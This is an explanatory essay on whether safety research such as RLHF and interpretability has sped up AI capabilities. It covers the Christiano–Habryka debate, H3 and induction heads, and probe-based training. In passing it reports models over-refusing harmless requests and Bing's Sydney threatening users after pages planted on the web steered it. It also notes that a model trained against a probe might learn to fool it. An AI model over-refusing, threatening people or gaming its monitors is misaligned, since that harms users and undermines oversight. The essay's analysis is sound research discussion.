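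Comparisons within one developer's models are more informative, because they remove some of the differences in safety training. Wang and colleagues found that the correlations within developers varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, has results for much newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 on capability and 0.11 on avoiding harm.

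However, *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that on long computer tasks, models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, especially proprietary ones. Its safety rate excludes failed attempts, so the result isn't just due to weaker models breaking down. Better planning may well help a model notice that a step is dangerous, as Hendrycks and Mazeika expected.

The answer may also depend on which kind of safety is measured. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* and found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that did well on two leading refusal tests tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless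 requests that look harmful. A developer could therefore raise some safety scores without adding any capability, by making the model refuse more.

### Models before and after preference training

A more direct approach is to train one model on human preferences and see what changes. RLHF, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, has three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.

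Next, the model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a number *r*, such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A's reward is one point higher than B's, people should choose A about 73% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher rewards. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the version trained on examples, because otherwise it might produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

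In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The *Safetywashing* correlations show preference scores rising with capability across released chat models, but they miss effects like this one, where a training method raised preference scores more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

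Ouyang and colleagues found that the same training lowered scores on several public capability tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning step reversed much of the drop, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. It lowered small models' scores on standard tests. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when they answered without examples, but about the same when the prompt included worked examples.

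That pattern suggests the larger models had become easier to use without being able to do much more. A base model asked to summarize a report may carry on as if the request were part of a longer document. It may do the job well if the prompt includes a few examples of reports and summaries, but RLHF lets the user leave those examples out.

Ouyang and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to about 71%, so prompting closed some of the gap but far from all of it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives a clearer result for academic ability. The base model averaged 73.7% across a set of exams, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%.

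These comparisons can't fully rule out new abilities. If researchers can't prompt a base model to do something, it may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right prompt. To make models more capable, developers now also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Comparing one of today's base models with its finished version would therefore show the combined effects of that training and RLHF.

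Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of capabilities externalities includes making a model easier to use. This mostly lets more people access abilities the model already has, as happened with ChatGPT, whereas a new ability extends what the most skilled users can do, including those with harmful aims.

Further training can also make a model less safe on some measures. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. They didn't isolate RLHF from the rest of the chat training, but their result suggests that a method can advance one safety goal at the expense of another.

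### Classing research by effects, methods or aims

Before-and-after tests come too late for someone deciding what to work on. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful descriptions of AI systems but poor ways to sort research by its effects. Important research often connects fields in unforeseen ways, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. In AI, methods for catching a model's errors may also produce better training data, and interpretability may help people get more capable behaviour out of a model.

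Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research they will consider useless or harmful. Ngo points out that much machine learning research only improves narrow applications, so it advances neither alignment nor general capabilities. He thinks this makes common headcounts of the two fields misleading. The claim that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one is therefore less reassuring. If many of those capabilities researchers work on narrow applications, safety researchers are a larger share of the people who could speed up general capabilities than that ratio suggests.

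Ngo proposes classifying research by its methods, on two scales. The first runs from improving average performance to preventing the worst failures, however rare. The second runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of a model's internal cognition. He calls work near the average-performance and engineering ends capabilities research, and his typical example is scaling up models. Work near the worst-failure and cognition ends is alignment research, such as agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. He places RLHF at the engineering end of the second scale and halfway along the first. Attempts to work out the mechanisms inside a model are also halfway along the first scale, but at the cognition end of the second.

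People can use this scheme before a project has any results, which is an advantage over measuring effects. But a project's place on it doesn't indicate how large its capabilities externality will be, as Ngo's own interpretability example shows. Ren and colleagues distrust such distinctions for a similar reason. ANLI and jailbreak tests both test how models handle hostile inputs, and the same verbal arguments seem to apply to both, but their capabilities correlations were 81.5% and about −30%, respectively.

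Some people who discussed Ngo's post would instead count work as alignment research if its main goal is to make AI systems aligned. This test is easy to apply because researchers usually know their own goals. But it would include a team that trained a frontier model to study its safety and exclude someone who only wanted to know how neural networks work, even if her findings did more for safety. If funders used the test, applicants would also have a reason to claim the right motives.

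A later review of Ngo's post keeps his emphasis on methods but replaces his first scale with one from fragile to robust. Fragile methods work if people can fix the system after each failure, while robust ones are for cases where even one failure is unacceptable. The reviewer admits that research at either end can advance capabilities, but argues that fragile methods are often enough for that and unlikely to be enough for alignment. Christiano is more hopeful about using fragile methods for alignment, since he expects much of the progress in safety to come from fixing problems that existing systems already have.

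## How much RLHF and interpretability sped AI up

Christiano's under-1% estimate was for safety research as a whole. The particular cases that people have argued about most are RLHF and interpretability.

### Why safety researchers built RLHF

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and started working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He explained in January 2023 that he had thought training on human ratings was the simplest plausible way to align an AI system, but had expected trouble once a system's actions became too hard for people to judge. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but these needed a working version of the basic method. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on.

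Christiano considered starting with simulated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team to apply the method to language models and finished a first project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. The team refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led the work that became InstructGPT.

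Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. This gives him some doubt about the RLHF work, because safety researchers could have left it to others and spent those years on something that suited small models. He still thinks the work was worthwhile, but its safety benefit was smaller than he had planned, which leaves less to weigh against any acceleration of capabilities.

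### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He credited it with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano thought this gave RLHF far too much credit. The underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. OpenAI had also put it in a free chat window open to anyone, before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

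The $10 billion figure sounded absurd to him until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large companies:

$10 billion ÷ $500 billion = 2%, and $10 billion ÷ $200 billion = 5%

Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed it would bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

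Habryka estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was aimed much more directly at advanced AI than most AI spending, so each dollar counted for three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano is right about supervised fine-tuning, RLHF's share of his estimate is probably only days. He separately guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

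Nearly every number here is a guess. Another participant doubted the investment total because it implied that large companies each had tens of thousands of people working on AI. He suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. With Habryka's $100 billion for startups added, $10 billion would be almost 7% of the total. The multiplier of three to five has even less evidence behind it, and Habryka admitted he was hugely uncertain about the comparison it came from. The best evidence for his view was ChatGPT's growth. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

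### Would supervised fine-tuning have been enough?

OpenAI had released two models that allowed a nearly direct comparison of training methods. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

OpenAI said that it might have trained the models on different data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap between them. Text-davinci-002 also depended on human ratings to select its training examples. If it did nearly as well, the reinforcement learning step added little, but OpenAI may still have needed human feedback.

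Worst answers may also be a better comparison than average quality, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about them, especially once thousands of people try to provoke them. Habryka treated Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and it insulted and threatened some users. Relying on the writer Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, Habryka called the chatbot economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had made the difference.

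But Sydney also repeated itself badly, and another participant pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning, did not. That suggests Microsoft did the supervised training poorly. Sydney could also search the web, where users planted pages to steer it. These differences make Sydney weak evidence about RLHF. The two OpenAI models are a better comparison. They support Christiano's position on quality but don't show how each model would have handled hostile users.

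Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that the only other laboratory with an RLHF system was Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, and might not have worked on it if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

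Some critics replied to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing for safety. He answered that the main effect of most research is to make things happen sooner. That seems right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Anyone who discounts how much RLHF sped up AI because it was bound to be developed must also discount its safety benefit.

### Would a delay have lasted?

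Christiano also doubts that time gained by avoiding RLHF would have been worth much. If AI systems had stayed awkward to use, he argues, people would have underestimated them for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake. He would rather that developers reach transformative AI when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because at $1 billion they could still scale up very quickly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when dangerous systems are close, so he thinks an early delay gains little, and faster progress later would cancel most of that gain.

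This argument is persuasive about public attention. ChatGPT revealed abilities that models largely already had, and Christiano expected GPT-4 to reveal them anyway. If he is right, the public noticed them at most about fifteen weeks sooner because of ChatGPT, since that was the gap between the two releases.

It is less persuasive about the money that followed, which paid for new abilities. Without ChatGPT, those abilities would have arrived just as soon only if later spending had fully made up the difference. Habryka worried more about the number of companies involved, since he expected regulation to be much harder with Google and Microsoft both racing. Another participant expected the opposite, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that hold back smaller rivals, and frightened voters may demand such rules.

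### From human ratings to checkable answers

Since that argument was made, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program marks a model's solution to a mathematics problem or runs its code. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as critical to language models' success, particularly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

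This kind of training can improve ability much more than RLHF does. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a base model this way, without human ratings, to produce R1-Zero. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, whereas RLHF had barely changed GPT-4's exam average. Developers now also train agents at great scale. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was trained in 51 million isolated virtual machines. Companies rarely publish how much each stage of training contributes, so outsiders can't calculate this method's percentage contribution to the strongest models of 2026.

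This line of work may owe something to safety research. In 2023 an OpenAI team that included Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, studied process supervision, in which people mark every step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem. A reward model trained on these marks was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers alone. The team saw a safety benefit in rewarding reasoning that people had approved, and was also pleased by the improved performance, which the minimal-externalities rule would have treated as a warning.

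But DeepSeek listed reward models for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts, and rewarded R1-Zero mainly for correct final answers. OpenAI has said little about how it rewards its own reasoning models, so it remains unproven that process supervision helped produce them. RLHF more likely helped by providing infrastructure and experience. Irving's team had to build the infrastructure for training language models on human feedback, and a company that already runs RLHF has much of the code and experience it needs to replace the human rating with an automatic check. How much time that saved is unknown.

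### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

For interpretability, the best-known case is a language-model design called H3. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones. If the text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, *x*, and updates it with each new input *u*:

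*x*ᵢ = A*x*ᵢ₋₁ + B*u*ᵢ

This is much cheaper for long texts, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks to look for the reason. They drew on work at Anthropic by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who had found attention heads, called induction heads, that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, these heads predict "B". Olsson and colleagues suggested that they might account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

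In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and should answer "2". Two earlier state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on these tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to add the mechanisms they lacked. One part of H3 stores the last few tokens, and another can hold a value for the rest of the text. When "2" arrives just after "a", a multiplication writes it to the long-term store, and a second multiplication retrieves it when "a" appears again.

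| Test | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head, % correct | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall, % correct | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Perplexity on web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. H3 closed most of its perplexity gap to attention. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6 and beat the Transformer, but the same hybrid built from Gated State Spaces reached 19.8. Most of the hybrid's lead therefore came from adding attention, which has nothing to do with induction heads.

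Interpretability helped Fu and colleagues identify the problem more than design the solution. They took the multiplications from linear attention, an existing form of attention that needs less compute, and researchers had tested neural networks on associative recall since the mid-2010s. The work on induction heads gave Fu and colleagues reason to think these toy tasks mattered for real language. Someone else might well have reached the same conclusion soon afterwards.

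### What became of H3

Magdalena Wache wrote up the case in 2023 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. She didn't expect H3 or its successor Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Still, the case made her take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought the case should change few minds, because none of the advances people had previously credited to interpretability had lasted in leading models.

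Interpretability research on induction heads has had a lasting influence on model architectures. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) started from the induction heads task, as H3 had, and built part of its architecture on H3. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size. According to Sebastian Raschka, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models use layers from Mamba-2, the next version. In March 2026, Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* listed hybrid models from Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot, Nvidia and IBM.

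Kimi (2026) describes K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It also replaces most ordinary attention with a form that needs less computation, Kimi Delta Attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* that, in a smaller model, a hybrid using this mechanism beat full attention under the same training recipe and needed up to 75% less memory for stored context. *MDN* (2026) calls the mechanism "specifically optimized for associative recall", which is one of H3's two tasks. But Zhang and colleagues present it as an extension of a different design, Gated DeltaNet, and the shared task doesn't show that it was derived from H3.

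A documented line of influence runs from induction heads through H3 and Mamba to models in use today, but interpretability accounts for only part of that progress. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) also traces later efficient software to the fast code that Fu and colleagues wrote for H3, which was engineering, not interpretability research.

In a January 2023 thread, Hendrycks said he could not name a state-of-the-art model whose gain in accuracy came from interpretability. Another participant had already linked to the H3 paper, but H3 was not a leading model, so it didn't refute him. An older case might refute him. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining a network's outputs to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. Hendrycks himself uses ImageNet accuracy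 as the measure of general capability for vision.

Potts says interpretability has led to a very long list of improvements, and he wants more of them. His list is longer partly because he counts informal studies of how attention behaves as interpretability. He also thinks interpretability has not come close to making AI safer so far. If he is right on both points, the field has done worse by the standard of differential progress than Hendrycks believed.

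### Whether to publish

H3 also prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to ask in 2023 which interpretability research people should publish. They saw three ways such research could advance capabilities: it could produce an improvement directly, give capabilities researchers an idea, or help them find out faster why a model fails. They knew of no case where it had produced an improvement directly. As examples of it giving researchers an idea, they had two papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation.

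They expected the risk to grow as the research succeeded, since tools that explain models well enough to help with alignment should also help people make models more capable. They also thought a few findings would account for most of the benefit and harm, so a record of harmless publications doesn't show that the next one is safe. They recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

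Nate Soares supports interpretability research, but wants researchers to keep a finding private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier, sharing it only with people who have committed not to use it for that purpose. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings. If interpretability researchers ever learn enough to matter for alignment, he expects them to stumble on serious capability gains first. He also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, because it does far more damage.

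Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed strong barriers to publishing interpretability work. He argued that the field is hard and needs many people, including academics, and that secrecy would damage it while it is young. He cared more about which projects people choose, because he thought research that is harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

H3 supports both sides to some extent. Olsson and colleagues were trying to understand Transformers in general, and a reviewer in 2022 probably could not have predicted which architecture their work would inspire. Withholding all research that general would have meant withholding much of the field's work.

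### Interpretability as a training signal

Researchers have since begun to use interpretability in training itself. The company Goodfire wants to make this routine, and Prasad and colleagues, who work there, tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reduce false claims in long answers:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
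2. When a claim looks false, the model has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning trains the model toward higher scores.

A model trained against a probe might learn to fool the probe instead of fixing its mistakes. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which training could not change.

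The full system produced 58% fewer false claims, and the trained model on its own produced 10% fewer. Most of the reduction therefore came from the probes catching and correcting claims while the model wrote, although Goodfire describes the result as using reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations by half. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and judged the results, so part of the gain may reflect that model's tendencies.

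The training barely changed the model's general capabilities. On ten standard benchmarks, the model's MMLU score fell by 2 points, its GPQA score rose by 1, and the other eight scores changed by less than a point. It also made as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. The method passes the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend about as well as any method could.

The method could still have a large externality. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where answers are easy to check, and probes can inexpensively score tasks where they aren't. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on scoring during the first 300 training steps, and estimated that the same scoring by Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They hope to use the same approach to train models to write shorter code and reason more briefly without losing performance.

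No evidence so far shows that this has sped up the development of leading models. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath acknowledged that the techniques were immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.
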